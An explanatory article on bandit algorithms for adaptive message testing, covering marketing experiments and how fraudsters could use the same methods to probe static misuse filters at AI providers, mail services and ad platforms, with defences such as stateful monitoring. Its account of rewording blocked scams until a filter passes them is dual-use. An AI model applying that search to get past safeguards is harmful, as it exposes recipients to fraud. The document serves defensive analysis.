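# Adaptive testing of persuasive messages and the limits of fixed misuse filters

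## The two tests a harmful message must pass

In adaptive message testing, a sender tries several versions of a message, watches how people respond, and sends more of the versions that do well while the campaign is still running. Marketers use it for adverts, emails and web pages. It works just as well for fraudsters, propagandists and anyone else who sends messages in bulk and can count the results.

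Suppose a fraudster has ten versions of an email that asks for a password. On the first day, he sends fifty copies of each. Six versions get no replies, three get one each, and one gets four. On the second day, he sends mostly the version that got four replies, plus a few copies of the others in case the first day's results were luck. After a week, nearly all the mail uses one or two versions. The fraudster now knows which versions work on these recipients, but not why. Each version of the email is a *variant*, and the result of a trial (a click, a reply, a payment) is its *reward*.

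### Exploring and exploiting

Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and has to decide which to play and how often. *Exploitation* means playing the machine that has paid best so far, and *exploration* means playing another to find out whether it is better. A coin spent on one can't be spent on the other. A gambler who explores too little may settle on a mediocre machine after a lucky start, while one who explores too much wastes coins on machines that have already proved poor. *Regret* is the reward lost by not playing the best machine from the start, and a *bandit algorithm* is a rule for dividing the coins, designed to keep regret low.

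The usual alternative in marketing is to show each advert to an equal share of the audience, stop the test, and spend all the remaining money on the winner. Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader (2017), in *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, point out that nobody can know in advance how long the test should last. They recommend "earning while learning", a gradual shift of the audience towards the better adverts. This method, which they note also suits emails and mailed catalogues, does not require the message to be honest.

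The textbook problem assumes that playing a machine changes neither that machine nor its neighbours, and that every machine's pay-out rate stays constant. Both assumptions matter for defenders. Schwartz and colleagues made the second one when they ran adverts for a retail bank, treating the conversion rate of each advert on each website (the share of people shown the advert who went on to apply for an account) as unknown but constant.

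### A filter and a reader

A fraudulent email makes money only if it gets past a filter, meaning any safeguard that can block it, and then persuades a person to act. The *filter response* is what the sender learns about whether the safeguard allowed or blocked the message. The *audience response* is what the sender learns from the people who received it.

Because a message must pass both tests, the most persuasive variant need not be the best one. A bland email that gets through the filter 90% of the time and fools 1% of the people who see it produces nine victims per thousand copies. A bolder version that fools 4% but gets through only 20% of the time produces eight. A sender who counts only victims will come to favour the bland email without learning that the filter was the reason, while one who sees the filter's and the recipients' responses separately can work on each weakness. Persuasiveness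 can also be improved considerably. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that tailoring emails to their recipients almost tripled the click rate.

The best data on whether criminals test their messages this way come from *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team trained detectors to recognise AI-written email and calibrated them on mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025 the detectors classified 51% of spam as AI-written, and 14% of business email compromise, the targeted fraud in which someone asks, say, a finance chief for a wire transfer. The AI-written emails were more formal and grammatical than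 the human ones but no more urgent, so the attackers seem to have kept their tactics and changed the wording.

Barracuda adds that attackers "appear" to be testing wordings to see which get past defences and which draw more clicks, much as marketers do. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, drops the "appear" and lists such testing among the key findings. Keeping the word is safer, because the researchers were working from a set of emails, some of them reworded copies of one another. Testing would produce such copies, but so would a sender who merely wanted to evade filters that search for duplicates. The set also consisted of emails that Barracuda had detected, which makes it a poor guide to the variants that got through.

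The tools on sale are more direct evidence of intent. Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (2025) describes a criminal bulk-mail toolkit whose dashboard shows both delivery and engagement. Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026) describes a phishing kit that tests emails against spam filters and rewrites the ones that fail. A list of features shows what buyers want, but it is little evidence of how well the product works.

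So far there are mostly forecasts about propaganda. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning variants faster than any human team could. They compare this with the Russian Internet Research Agency's manually run Twitter campaign in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of that campaign's content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that cost and slow iteration hold back human operators. They may be right, but a bandit algorithm can only find the best of the variants it is given, and even that one may not change anyone's vote.

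### Two very different kinds of answer

A filter at an AI provider returns a result in real time, and usually the same result for the same item. Recipients' responses are much harder to learn from. If one variant has a 3% click rate and another has 5%, and the fraudster sends fifty copies of each, the weaker variant will get more clicks about one time in five. Results also depend on who receives the message. In the bank's campaign, Schwartz and colleagues found that conversion rates differed more between placements (a given website or target group) than between adverts.

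Trials on people also use more resources. A recipient who has deleted or reported one version of a scam is no longer a fresh subject for the next. On advertising platforms, the sender also pays for each trial. Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* cites an investment scam that spent more than £21,000 on over 250 adverts in a single month, or roughly £84 an advert. That sum paid for reaching victims as well as learning about them, so it is only a rough guide to the price of a test.

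| | Filter response | Audience response |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Real time at an AI provider, about a day at advert review | Hours to weeks |
| Noise | Low: the same item mostly gets the same answer | High: most people do nothing, whichever variant they receive |
| Cost per trial | Close to nothing, until the sender loses the account | A used-up recipient, or the price of an advert |
| Who can observe it | The sender and the operator of the filter | The sender and, in part, the service that carries the message |
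| Who can alter it | The operator of the filter | The service that carries the message, and the recipients |

Only the last row gives defenders something they can use, because a filter does not have to answer with a plain yes or no. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, explains that when a classifier suspects a user of trying to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer. The user still gets a reply, but it is less informative than a refusal. Mail services often send no reply at all, so the sender can't tell from the silence whether a message went to the junk folder or the recipient ignored it.

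Platforms can also affect how audiences respond, sometimes to the fraudster's benefit. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces articles based on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the platform tries to match adverts to each user's interests. This helps scammers reach likely victims while they search for an effective message.

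### Where the filters sit

The earliest chance to stop a harmful message comes when someone asks an AI model to write it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one classifier that reads the user's request and another that reads the model's output as it streams out. Developers also train models themselves to decline requests for fraudulent content.

Fraud is hard for filters of this kind to catch. The default system described in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* checks requests and outputs for four kinds of harm: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. A polite email from a fake bank contains none of them. A provider could add a category for fraud, but a scam may match a real bank's message word for word. The harm depends on who sends the message and where its link leads, and the AI provider usually sees neither. A stricter filter would catch more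 scams, but it would also raise the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it flags, which would hurt honest marketers.

Email services check the message at a later stage and have more evidence, since they can examine the sending account and the links as well as the words. Detection is still possible when AI wrote the text. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a campaign to steal passwords that the company detected in August 2025, and argues that attackers who use AI often leave new traces that detectors can find.

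On advertising platforms, the filter is a review before publication. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a mainly automated check that typically finishes within 24 hours, and Meta may review an advert again once it is live. Google's *About the ad review process* gives a similar time, one business day for most adverts, and the review starts whenever an advertiser creates or edits an advert. An advertiser trying ten rewordings in a row, each based on the last verdict, could therefore need more than a week, while the same ten tries at an AI provider might take a few minutes.

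Reviewing an advert is separate from acting against the advertiser, and the threshold for action can be high. According to documents described in Reuters articles reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, and charges higher prices to likely scammers who fall below that threshold. Meta's spokesman said the documents "present a selective view". If the threshold is as Reuters reported, an advertiser whom Meta considers 90% likely to be a fraud can keep buying adverts and learning how audiences respond.

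An attacker can avoid the AI provider altogether by downloading a published model and running it on their own machine. Schroeder and colleagues say that the release of such models helps lower the barrier to influence campaigns. Nobody else checks the attacker's requests or the model's output, so the only remaining filters are those at the mail service or advertising platform that delivers the message. A provider's safeguards can keep fraudsters off its own models and expose those who try to use them, but they cannot protect a recipient from text written elsewhere.

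### What makes a filter static

A *static filter* evaluates each item separately and keeps its rule fixed while the attacker searches. People tend to confuse these two properties.

Because of the first property, someone whose email has just been blocked can reword it and try again, and the filter will judge the new version without regard to the earlier ones, even if it is the twentieth rewording of one scam from one account. An operator can remove this advantage with a stateful monitor, a detector that remembers earlier items and judges new ones together with them. Microsoft monitors for abusive content and behaviour in addition to running its content filter. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then examines the summaries for signs of trouble across an account, in order to catch behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. The company gives automated influence operations as an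 example. A second review of a live advert does not remove the advantage by itself, because it checks the same item again without considering earlier ones.

Another weakness of a fixed rule is that the line between what it allows and what it forbids does not move, so an attacker can find it by trial and error. The Reuters articles report that in the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the platform's policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Nobody has shown that those scammers found the line by trial and error, and they could have read the policy or been lucky. But an operator who retrains the classifier or rewrites the policy forces an attacker to look for the line again.

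The two remedies are independent. An operator may retrain a filter every night but still have it check each email separately, and a monitor that keeps a long record of past messages may apply the same rule for years.

To an attacker, a static filter behaves like the row of slot machines in the textbook problem. Trying one variant doesn't affect how the filter treats the next, and a variant that passed yesterday will pass today. A filter that remembers earlier attempts undermines the first assumption, and one whose rule changes undermines the second. Other defences leave the filter unchanged and hinder the attacker's search by limiting the number of tries or by making the answers slower, vaguer or false. All these defences cost money or inconvenience honest users, and an attacker can adapt to them as well as to an audience. Anyone who runs a safeguard therefore needs to know which defences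 still work when the attacker learns from each answer.

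## How bandit algorithms find the best message

A sender has K variants of a message, and each person who receives variant k clicks with some unknown probability pₖ. In each trial, the sender sends one variant to one person and records a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. After M trials, variant k has been sent mₖ times. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls this the stochastic bandit problem. As in the slot-machine problem, the click probabilities are assumed to be constant and the trials independent.

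Write b for the click probability of the best variant. Regret is the number of clicks that M copies of the best variant would bring on average, minus the number that the sender's actual mixture brings on average. Each copy of variant k costs b − pₖ clicks, so:

regret = the sum, over all variants, of (b − pₖ) × (expected number of trials of variant k)

If the best variant has a click rate of 5% and another has 3%, sending 2,000 copies of the weaker one produces, on average, 40 fewer clicks than sending the best one. This shortfall is called regret. A sender can't calculate it during a campaign because it depends on the best variant's true click rate, which the sender doesn't know. Researchers instead use regret to compare rules for choosing messages, either mathematically or in simulations.

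### Four rules for dividing the trials

*Test-then-rollout*, the usual method, splits the test audience evenly among the variants and then sends the leading variant to everyone else. If the wrong variant wins the test, the sender keeps using it until the campaign ends, because later results don't change the choice.

Updating the leader after every trial doesn't fix this. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulated a "greedy" rule that always plays whichever option looks best so far. The three options succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the rule started with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tried the worst option first and succeeded twice, its estimate for that option rose well above 50%, while the estimates for the two untried options stayed at 50%. More trials pulled the estimate towards the true 70%, which is still above 50%, so the rule kept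 choosing the worst option.

*Epsilon-greedy* forces some exploration by picking a variant at random with a small probability ε, say 10%, and otherwise picking the leader. It can't get stuck for good, but it keeps wasting copies on weaker variants, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the campaign. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that shrinking ε over time works if the speed is right, but the right speed depends on the gap between the best variant and the runner-up, which the sender doesn't know before the test.

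*UCB1* (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound") replaces random exploration with optimism. It gives each variant a score and always sends the one with the highest. Schwartz and colleagues give the formula:

score of variant k = observed click rate of variant k + √(2 ln M / mₖ)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the sender tries a variant more often and grows slowly while the sender tries others, so the sender eventually returns to every variant. Suppose the first of two variants has 4 clicks from 100 copies and the second has 9 from 100. Both get a bonus of about 0.33, which makes their scores 0.37 and 0.42, so the sender uses the second variant for the next copy. If its click rate stays at 9%, the second variant keeps the higher score for about 40 copies. By then its bonus has shrunk enough that the sender tries the first variant again.

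A bonus of 33 percentage points is much larger than click rates of 4% and 9%. UCB1 assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a 50% click rate. At a 5% click rate, the variance is about a fifth of that. UCB1 therefore explores far more than it needs to when most people ignore the messages. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a later rule, KL-UCB, that removes most of this excess exploration.

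### One step of Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the fourth rule, *Thompson sampling*, in 1933 to divide patients between two medical treatments. It gives each variant a share of the trials equal to the probability that the variant is the best. For example, an option with a 23% chance of being the best has a 23% chance of getting the next observation (Scott, 2014, *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*).

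To calculate that chance, the sender needs a prior, a belief about the click rates before any data come in. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The algorithm in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) then stores only two numbers for each variant, its successes S and its failures F. The updated belief about the click rate is a bell-like curve called the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution.

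The first of the two variants, with 4 clicks and 96 failures, has the distribution Beta(5, 97), which averages 4.9%. The second, with 9 clicks and 91 failures, has Beta(10, 92), which averages 9.8%. The algorithm draws one plausible click rate at random from each distribution and sends the variant with the higher draw. The distributions overlap, so the first variant sometimes has the higher draw (7% against 6%, for example), but the second has it about 92% of the time. Given the prior and the data, that is also the probability that the second variant is better. In a batch of 1,000 copies, about 920 would carry the second variant.

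Suppose the early lead was mostly luck, and both variants have a 5% click rate in this batch. The second variant now has 55 clicks from 1,020 copies and the first has 8 from 180. The chance that the second is better falls to a little over 60%, and the algorithm reduces its share of the next batch to match, without anyone having to notice the mistake or restart the test.

| Rule | Copies of the weaker-looking variant in the next 1,000 | What the sender must choose beforehand |
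|---|---|---|
| Test-then-rollout | 500 during the test, none after it | The length of the test |
| Epsilon-greedy, with ε at 10% | 50 | ε, or the speed at which it shrinks |
| UCB1, updated after every copy | About 320, if the click rates stay at 4% and 9% | Nothing |
| Thompson sampling | About 80 | A prior |

Thompson sampling also chooses what to explore more sensibly than epsilon-greedy. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. The second and third both have a 40% success rate, and epsilon-greedy explores them equally often, even though the third might be the best option and the second has almost no chance of being so. Thompson sampling gives about 82% of the trials to the first option, 18% to the third and almost none to the second.

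The choice of prior can speed up or slow down learning. A uniform prior is unrealistic for adverts because it makes a 70% click rate as likely as a 2% one. Russo and colleagues suggest basing the prior on earlier adverts with a similar style, for example by using a curve that almost rules out click rates above 5%. In their simulations, an algorithm with a well-chosen prior learned faster than one that started from the uniform prior. A sender with records of past campaigns can therefore find the best message faster than a newcomer who uses the same software.

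### Batches, delays and different audiences

A sender rarely updates after every message. Scott notes that a website may take minutes, hours or a day to move its results from the system that records them to the one that chooses the next version, and thousands of visitors may arrive in the meantime. Plain UCB1 handles this delay badly because its scores don't change until new data come in, so the whole batch goes to one variant. Thompson sampling spreads the batch across variants, which keeps the sender from showing everyone in it the wrong one.

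Infrequent updates don't always hurt results much. Schwartz and colleagues changed the mix of adverts about once a week in their bank campaign. When they simulated daily updates instead, the rules that benefited most improved by about 3%, and Thompson sampling improved by 1% or 2%. But the first week of the campaign alone supplied over 150 million showings to learn from. A sender with a few thousand recipients and time for only two or three batches would probably lose more by updating slowly.

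Late rewards cause a different problem. A click may come within minutes, while a purchase or a payment may take days. If the algorithm counts everyone who hasn't yet paid as a failure, it will underrate the most recently sent variant and any variant that persuades people slowly. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) treats immediate, delayed and corrupted feedback as separate cases. The simple remedy is to wait until each trial has had time to produce a result, which slows learning.

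Timing can lead an algorithm to the wrong choice even when rewards arrive promptly. Scott gives an example in which version A of a web page does slightly better during the week, when people browse, and version B does much better at the weekend, when they buy. With enough weekday traffic, the algorithm may settle on A before the first weekend. A conventional test can produce the same error, but Scott considers the bandit algorithm more prone to it because it tends to finish sooner.

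A *contextual bandit* deals with this by recording the circumstances of each trial, such as the day, the country or the website, and estimating how they affect the reward. The simplest kind still looks for a single best variant, but gives a variant more credit for a sale made where sales are rare than for one made where they are common. A more complex kind lets the best variant differ from group to group, so that visitors in Asia might see a different page from visitors in Europe. Scott says that with detailed enough data, each group can be a single person.

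Learning what works for whom takes more data. Ten variants and one audience mean ten unknown click rates, while ten variants and twenty audiences mean two hundred. To avoid starting from nothing in each group, the algorithm can assume that the groups resemble one another. Schwartz and colleagues did this with a model that pulled the estimates for websites with little data towards the average of all the websites. The assumption saves trials where it holds and hides real differences where it doesn't. (Bandits whose variants expire or change over time need further adjustments, because old results stop being a guide.)

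### Why close variants are expensive to separate

All these rules spend some copies on weak variants, and no cleverer rule could avoid it. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit the proof to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, who published it in 1985 together with the first upper confidence bound. For clicks and other yes-or-no rewards, the *Lai-Robbins lower bound* applies to any rule that does reasonably well whatever the true click rates happen to be. In a long campaign, the regret of such a rule is at least about:

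ln M × the sum, over the weaker variants, of (b − pₖ) / kl(pₖ, b)

where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The quantity kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much evidence one trial of variant k provides, on average, against its click rate being as high as b.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof compares two hypothetical worlds. In the first, variant k is weaker than the best one. The second is identical except that k is slightly better than all the others. A good rule has to select k most of the time in the second world, so in the first it must keep trying k until there is enough evidence to tell the two worlds apart. Dropping k in the second world would mean using a weaker variant in nearly all of the M trials, so the chance of this mistake can be only about one in M. Being that certain takes about ln M units of evidence. Each trial of k supplies kl(pₖ,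 b) units, so the rule must try it about ln M / kl(pₖ, b) times.

When two click rates are close, kl shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them. Halving the gap leaves each trial with a quarter of the evidence. Suppose a sender mails a million people and the best variant has a click rate of 5%. According to the bound, a rival with a rate of 3% needs about 2,800 trials, which cost 57 clicks. A rival with a rate of 4.5% needs about 51,000 trials, which cost 254 clicks. Each copy of the closer rival does less harm, but the sender has to send so many more of them that the total loss is greater. (The bound describes the long run, so these figures are only approximate.)

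The regret of both UCB1 and Thompson sampling grows logarithmically with the number of trials, M. Going from a million trials to a billion multiplies ln M by only 1.5, so the clicks lost to exploration soon become a small share of a long campaign's total. The sender also doesn't need to separate two variants that perform almost equally. Sending a variant with a 4.99% click rate instead of one with a 5% rate loses an average of one click per 10,000 copies.

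### Earning while learning and identifying the best variant

A researcher studying which wording persuades people needs to know which variant is best, as does a company choosing a slogan for the next ten years, while a marketer who wants as many sales as possible can leave two good variants unseparated. Finding the best one is called *best-variant identification*, or best-arm identification in the mathematical literature. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) describes two forms of the problem. With a fixed budget, the number of trials is given and the aim is to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. With fixed confidence, the permitted chance of error is given and the aim is to reach it in as few trials as possible.

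Rules that minimise regret explore too slowly to identify the best option quickly, while the best rules for identification explore too aggressively to keep regret low, according to *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (2018). In the Thompson example, once 92% of the copies go to one variant, the sender learns a lot about the favourite but little about its rival, and the smaller sample limits how reliably the two can be compared.

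In *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) calculated the fewest trials any method would need to identify the better of two variants, and found that for yes-or-no rewards an even split comes very close to that minimum. They also found that checking the results continuously and stopping when they look decisive shouldn't be expected to shorten the average test for a given chance of error. The advantage of continuous checking is that the sender needn't guess in advance how hard the comparison will be.

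Scott seems to say the opposite, calling bandit experiments "dramatically more efficient" than traditional ones at finding the best option. He simulated a website with 100 visitors a day and two versions, one turning 0.1% of visitors into customers and the other 0.11%. A traditional test with a 95% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4.5 million visits, or roughly 125 years. Scott ran Thompson sampling 100 times, ending each run once switching versions would probably gain less than 1%. It picked the better version in 84 runs, and 29 runs finished within a year. About two-thirds of the runs lost fewer than ten customers by showing visitors the weaker version, while a traditional test of comparable power would lose more than a hundred.

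The bandit does lose fewer customers, but much of the time it saves comes from answering an easier question. The traditional test limits the chance of wrongly declaring a winner to 5% when the two versions are equally good. Scott's stopping rule has no such limit, because a business loses nothing by switching between two equally good pages. A traditional experimenter who dropped the limit and picked the leader after an even split would need about 415,000 visits to be right 84% of the time. Keeping the limit raises the figure to about 2.9 million. Scott's results and those of Kaufmann and colleagues can therefore both be right.

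Like the marketer, a fraudster has no use for statistical significance. Some fraudsters, such as those who expect to lose an account by the evening, have even less reason to look for the very best variant. Their position is much like that of a gambler described by Russo and colleagues, who plays only until his friends arrive, which could be at any moment. If he expects to have fewer plays than there are machines, he does better to stay with the best of the first few he tries.

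### How many people a comparison takes

The traditional formula is still the quickest way to see which differences a sender could hope to detect. In the version that Select Statistics uses for its online calculator, the number of people needed for each variant is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines two conventional standards. The 1.96 sets significance at 5%, so a test of two equally good variants will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets power at 80%, so the test will detect a difference of the assumed size 80% of the time. The square brackets contain the scatter in the results, and the squared gap between the variants is in the denominator, as in the Lai-Robbins bound.

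| Rates compared | People needed per variant | Successes expected from the weaker variant |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% against 10% | About 270 | About 10 |
| 3.9% against 4.4% | About 25,000 | About 970 |
| 4.373 against 4.717 per million | About 600 million | About 2,600 |

The first pair comes from a phishing experiment, and a fraudster with a modest mailing list could detect that difference in an afternoon. The second pair has the same weaker rate but an improvement of only half a percentage point, so detecting it takes about 90 times as many people. The third pair shows account applications per million showings with an even split and with a bandit algorithm, from Schwartz and colleagues' simulations of the bank campaign. Detecting that difference would take a total of 1.2 billion showings, more than the whole campaign had.

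The last column shows why the third number is so large. When successes are rare, the precision of a comparison depends on the number of successes and hardly at all on how many people ignored the message. The third comparison needs fewer than three times as many successes as the second, but each success takes thousands of times as many people. For the same reason, if a fraudster compares variants by payments instead of clicks, and one person pays for every hundred who click, detecting the same proportional improvement takes about a hundred times as many recipients.

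Adaptive allocation lowers these numbers without changing their order of magnitude. The formulas of Kaufmann and colleagues imply that, for two variants, the best adaptive schedule can at most halve the number of trials an even split needs in the long run, and for clicks the saving is much smaller. The saving grows with the number of variants. If eight out of ten are much worse than the rest, a bandit algorithm soon stops sending them, while an even ten-way test keeps sending all ten until the end. But if the remaining two have click rates of 3.9% and 4.4%, telling them apart still takes tens of thousands of people.

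### A filter that always gives the same answer

The test needs this many recipients because people respond unpredictably. A filter that always returns the same result for the same message has no such variation. If one variant passes and another fails, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so both terms in the square brackets are zero. One query is therefore enough to show whether a variant passes. Testing twenty variants on the filter takes twenty queries, whereas comparing them on people, at 25,000 each, would take half a million recipients.

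A little randomness in the filter wouldn't change this much. If one message gets through 90% of the time and another 20%, the formula gives about four queries for each. The formula is crude for such small samples, but the number is clearly nearer to four than to 25,000. Learning from audiences takes many more queries because their responses are random and differ only slightly between messages, whereas a filter that gives a firm yes or no responds consistently and clearly separates the messages it allows from those it blocks.

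The conflict between earning and learning also almost disappears. As long as failed queries carry almost no penalty, the sender hardly needs a bandit algorithm and can try the variants one after another. The answers to these queries don't show whether a message would persuade anyone, and finding that out still requires testing it on hundreds or thousands of people.

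## What marketing experiments gained from adaptive testing

Learning which message works best takes many recipients, so it is worthwhile only if the winning message is much better than the one the sender would have used anyway. Companies have measured that difference in honest campaigns, some with hundreds of millions of impressions. The gains are usually a few percent, and better candidate messages have often produced larger gains than better methods of choosing among them.

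### A bank's banner adverts

Schwartz and colleagues ran their campaign with a large American retail bank for 62 days in the summer of 2012. The bank's adverts appeared more than 750 million times, on websites such as Yahoo, CNN and Yelp. Its agency had prepared four designs, each in three standard sizes, which made 12 banners. The space the bank had bought on each website determined the banner's size, so the algorithm chose only among the four designs.

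A version of Thompson sampling set the mix of designs for 80% of the showings. The other 20% were a control group, split equally among the designs. The reward was an application for a savings account. The bank had already paid for the space, so any extra applicants cost it nothing.

The conversion rate was 8% higher under the bandit algorithm than under an equal split. Schwartz and colleagues put the gain at about 240 new customers on top of 3,000. Those figures seem to assume that the whole campaign was run each way, because the published counts total only 3,362 applications across both groups. If the 8% is right, the algorithm's share of the traffic brought in about 200 people whom an equal split would have missed.

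The live result is encouraging but not conclusive. Only four or five people applied per million showings, so the margin of error is wide even with 750 million showings. The control group can have produced only about 630 applications, and for counts of that size the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 18%.

The researchers also replayed the campaign in simulations, 100 times for each of many rules. They treated each banner's conversion rate on each website at the end of the campaign as its true rate. The algorithm they had used live beat an equal split in every replay, again by an average of 8%.

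| What the rule learned | Rule | Average gain over an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for all websites | Test-then-rollout, greedy, epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling | 2–3% |
| An answer for each website, with estimates pulled towards the average | Thompson sampling, as in the live campaign | 8% |
| A separate answer for each website | Test-then-rollout | 7–10% |
| | Thompson sampling | 10% |
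| | Greedy or epsilon-greedy | 13–14% |
| | UCB1 | 0% |
| | UCB1 with a bonus fitted to the data | 14% |
| Everything, from the start | Perfect information | 36% |

Learning separately for each website made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. A design that did well on one website often did less well on another, and a rule that looked for a single winner lost most of the possible gain. Even the greedy rule, which can get stuck on a bad option, did very well, probably because the first week's traffic was enough to identify a good design on most of the bigger websites.

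UCB1 was the exception and kept dividing the showings almost equally, because its bonus for uncertainty shrinks too slowly. After a million showings split among four designs, the bonus is still about 2,000 times a conversion rate of five per million.

The simulations probably exaggerate what the better rules can gain. The 532 combinations of website, size and design averaged six applications each, and 200 had none. The replays treated these 2012 results as each banner's true performance, so some differences that were due to luck were built into the simulations as real ones. A rule that learns separately for each website can exploit these differences, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that the set-up may favour such rules. They also found that the version they used live gave less variable results, which makes it the safer choice for a campaign with less traffic.

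### Clicks are a poor stand-in for customers

The bank received a hundred clicks for every application, so learning from clicks is much faster than learning from applications. Many marketers do this, hoping that an advert that attracts clicks will also attract customers.

Schwartz and colleagues tested whether clicks could stand in for applications by rerunning their simulations with clicks as the reward and then counting applications. The rules that learned separately for each website won 8% to 12% fewer customers than when they learned from applications. These rules had originally beaten an equal split by roughly 10% to 14%, so learning from clicks erased nearly all of the gain. Rules that looked for a single winner lost less, but they had also gained little.

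The campaign's totals show how this can happen. Among banners of one size, the design with the highest click rate brought 3.2 applications per million showings, while the design with the lowest brought 4.9. The designs ran on different mixes of websites, which may explain part of the gap. The gap between audiences was even larger. Adverts on general web portals had a higher click rate than adverts aimed at people who had recently visited the bank's product page, but they brought about 2 applications per million showings, compared with 17 for the recent visitors.

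Across all 532 combinations, click rates and conversion rates had almost no correlation. This understates the true correlation a little, because rates based on six applications are so noisy that they would correlate weakly with anything. The loss from optimizing for clicks is therefore uncertain, and it will vary with the product. It is likely to be small when the sender wants little more than the click, as with a news site that earns money from page views.

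### What Upworthy's headline tests could detect

Upworthy, an American news publisher, was one such site. Its editors wrote several headlines for each article, showed them to equal shares of visitors, and then showed everyone else the one with the most clicks. The archive of these tests runs from January 2013 to April 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) counts 32,487 tests and 538 million showings in it. On average, each variant (a headline, an image or both) was shown about 3,570 times and had a click rate of 1.52%.

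Some of the differences were large. In one test, a headline about fracking in New York got 34 clicks from 2,734 showings when it mentioned Yoko Ono, while a plainer one about the city's water supply got 15 from 2,675. In another, one headline had a click rate of 2.9% and the other 1.0%.

Most differences must have been too small for the tests to detect. The formula for comparing two rates can be turned round to give the smallest difference that a test of a given size will reliably find. For two variants with an average click rate of 1.52%:

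smallest reliable difference = √(7.84 × 2 × 0.0152 × 0.9848 / 3,570) ≈ 0.008

The smallest difference Upworthy's tests could reliably detect was 0.8 percentage points, for example a click rate of 1.9% against 1.1%, so the better headline would have to attract about 70% more clicks than its rival. To detect a 10% improvement with the same reliability, Upworthy would have needed about 107,000 showings per headline, thirty times as many as it used. Ye and colleagues note that the company didn't calculate in advance how much traffic a test needed.

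Running such small tests may have been reasonable, since the editors had to pick a headline and the leader after 3,570 showings is more likely to be good than one picked at random. But they couldn't learn much about why a headline had won, and the winner's click rate in the test was a poor predictor of its click rate afterwards.

### Giving the algorithm a head start

A news article goes out of date in a day or two, so there is little time to test its headline. Ye and colleagues asked whether a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, could choose the headline instead.

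Survey respondents who were shown two headlines with significantly different click rates were no better than chance at picking the more popular one. Language models did somewhat better. Random guessing found the best of all the headlines in a test 33% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4 did so 38% to 40% of the time when simply asked. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 reached 47% after further training on Upworthy's own results, and GPT-4o reached 49% after similar training.

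The models tested were from 2024, and much more capable ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a publisher could expect today. However, no model could score 100%, because the headline recorded as best in the archive sometimes won by chance.

A prediction that is right less than half the time can still be useful at the start of a test, when the sender knows nothing else. LOLA (LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm) combines such predictions with a UCB bandit algorithm. It treats each prediction as the result of 1,000 earlier showings, so if the model predicts a click rate of 1.5%, the headline starts with 15 imaginary clicks. These imaginary results matter less as real ones come in.

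The model may badly overrate a weak headline, and it would then take many showings to correct the error. LOLA therefore calculates two scores for each headline, one with the imaginary showings and one without, and uses the lower one. The researchers chose the number 1,000 by trying several values on tests they had set aside for this purpose. A publisher with a better model could give its predictions more weight.

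Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with three alternatives in simulations based on the archive. These were the bandit algorithm without predictions, the language model without testing, and an A/B test that divided the first 20% of showings equally and gave the rest to the leading version. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative.

| Average showings available per headline | Gain over the A/B test | Gain over the plain bandit | Gain over the model alone |
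|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

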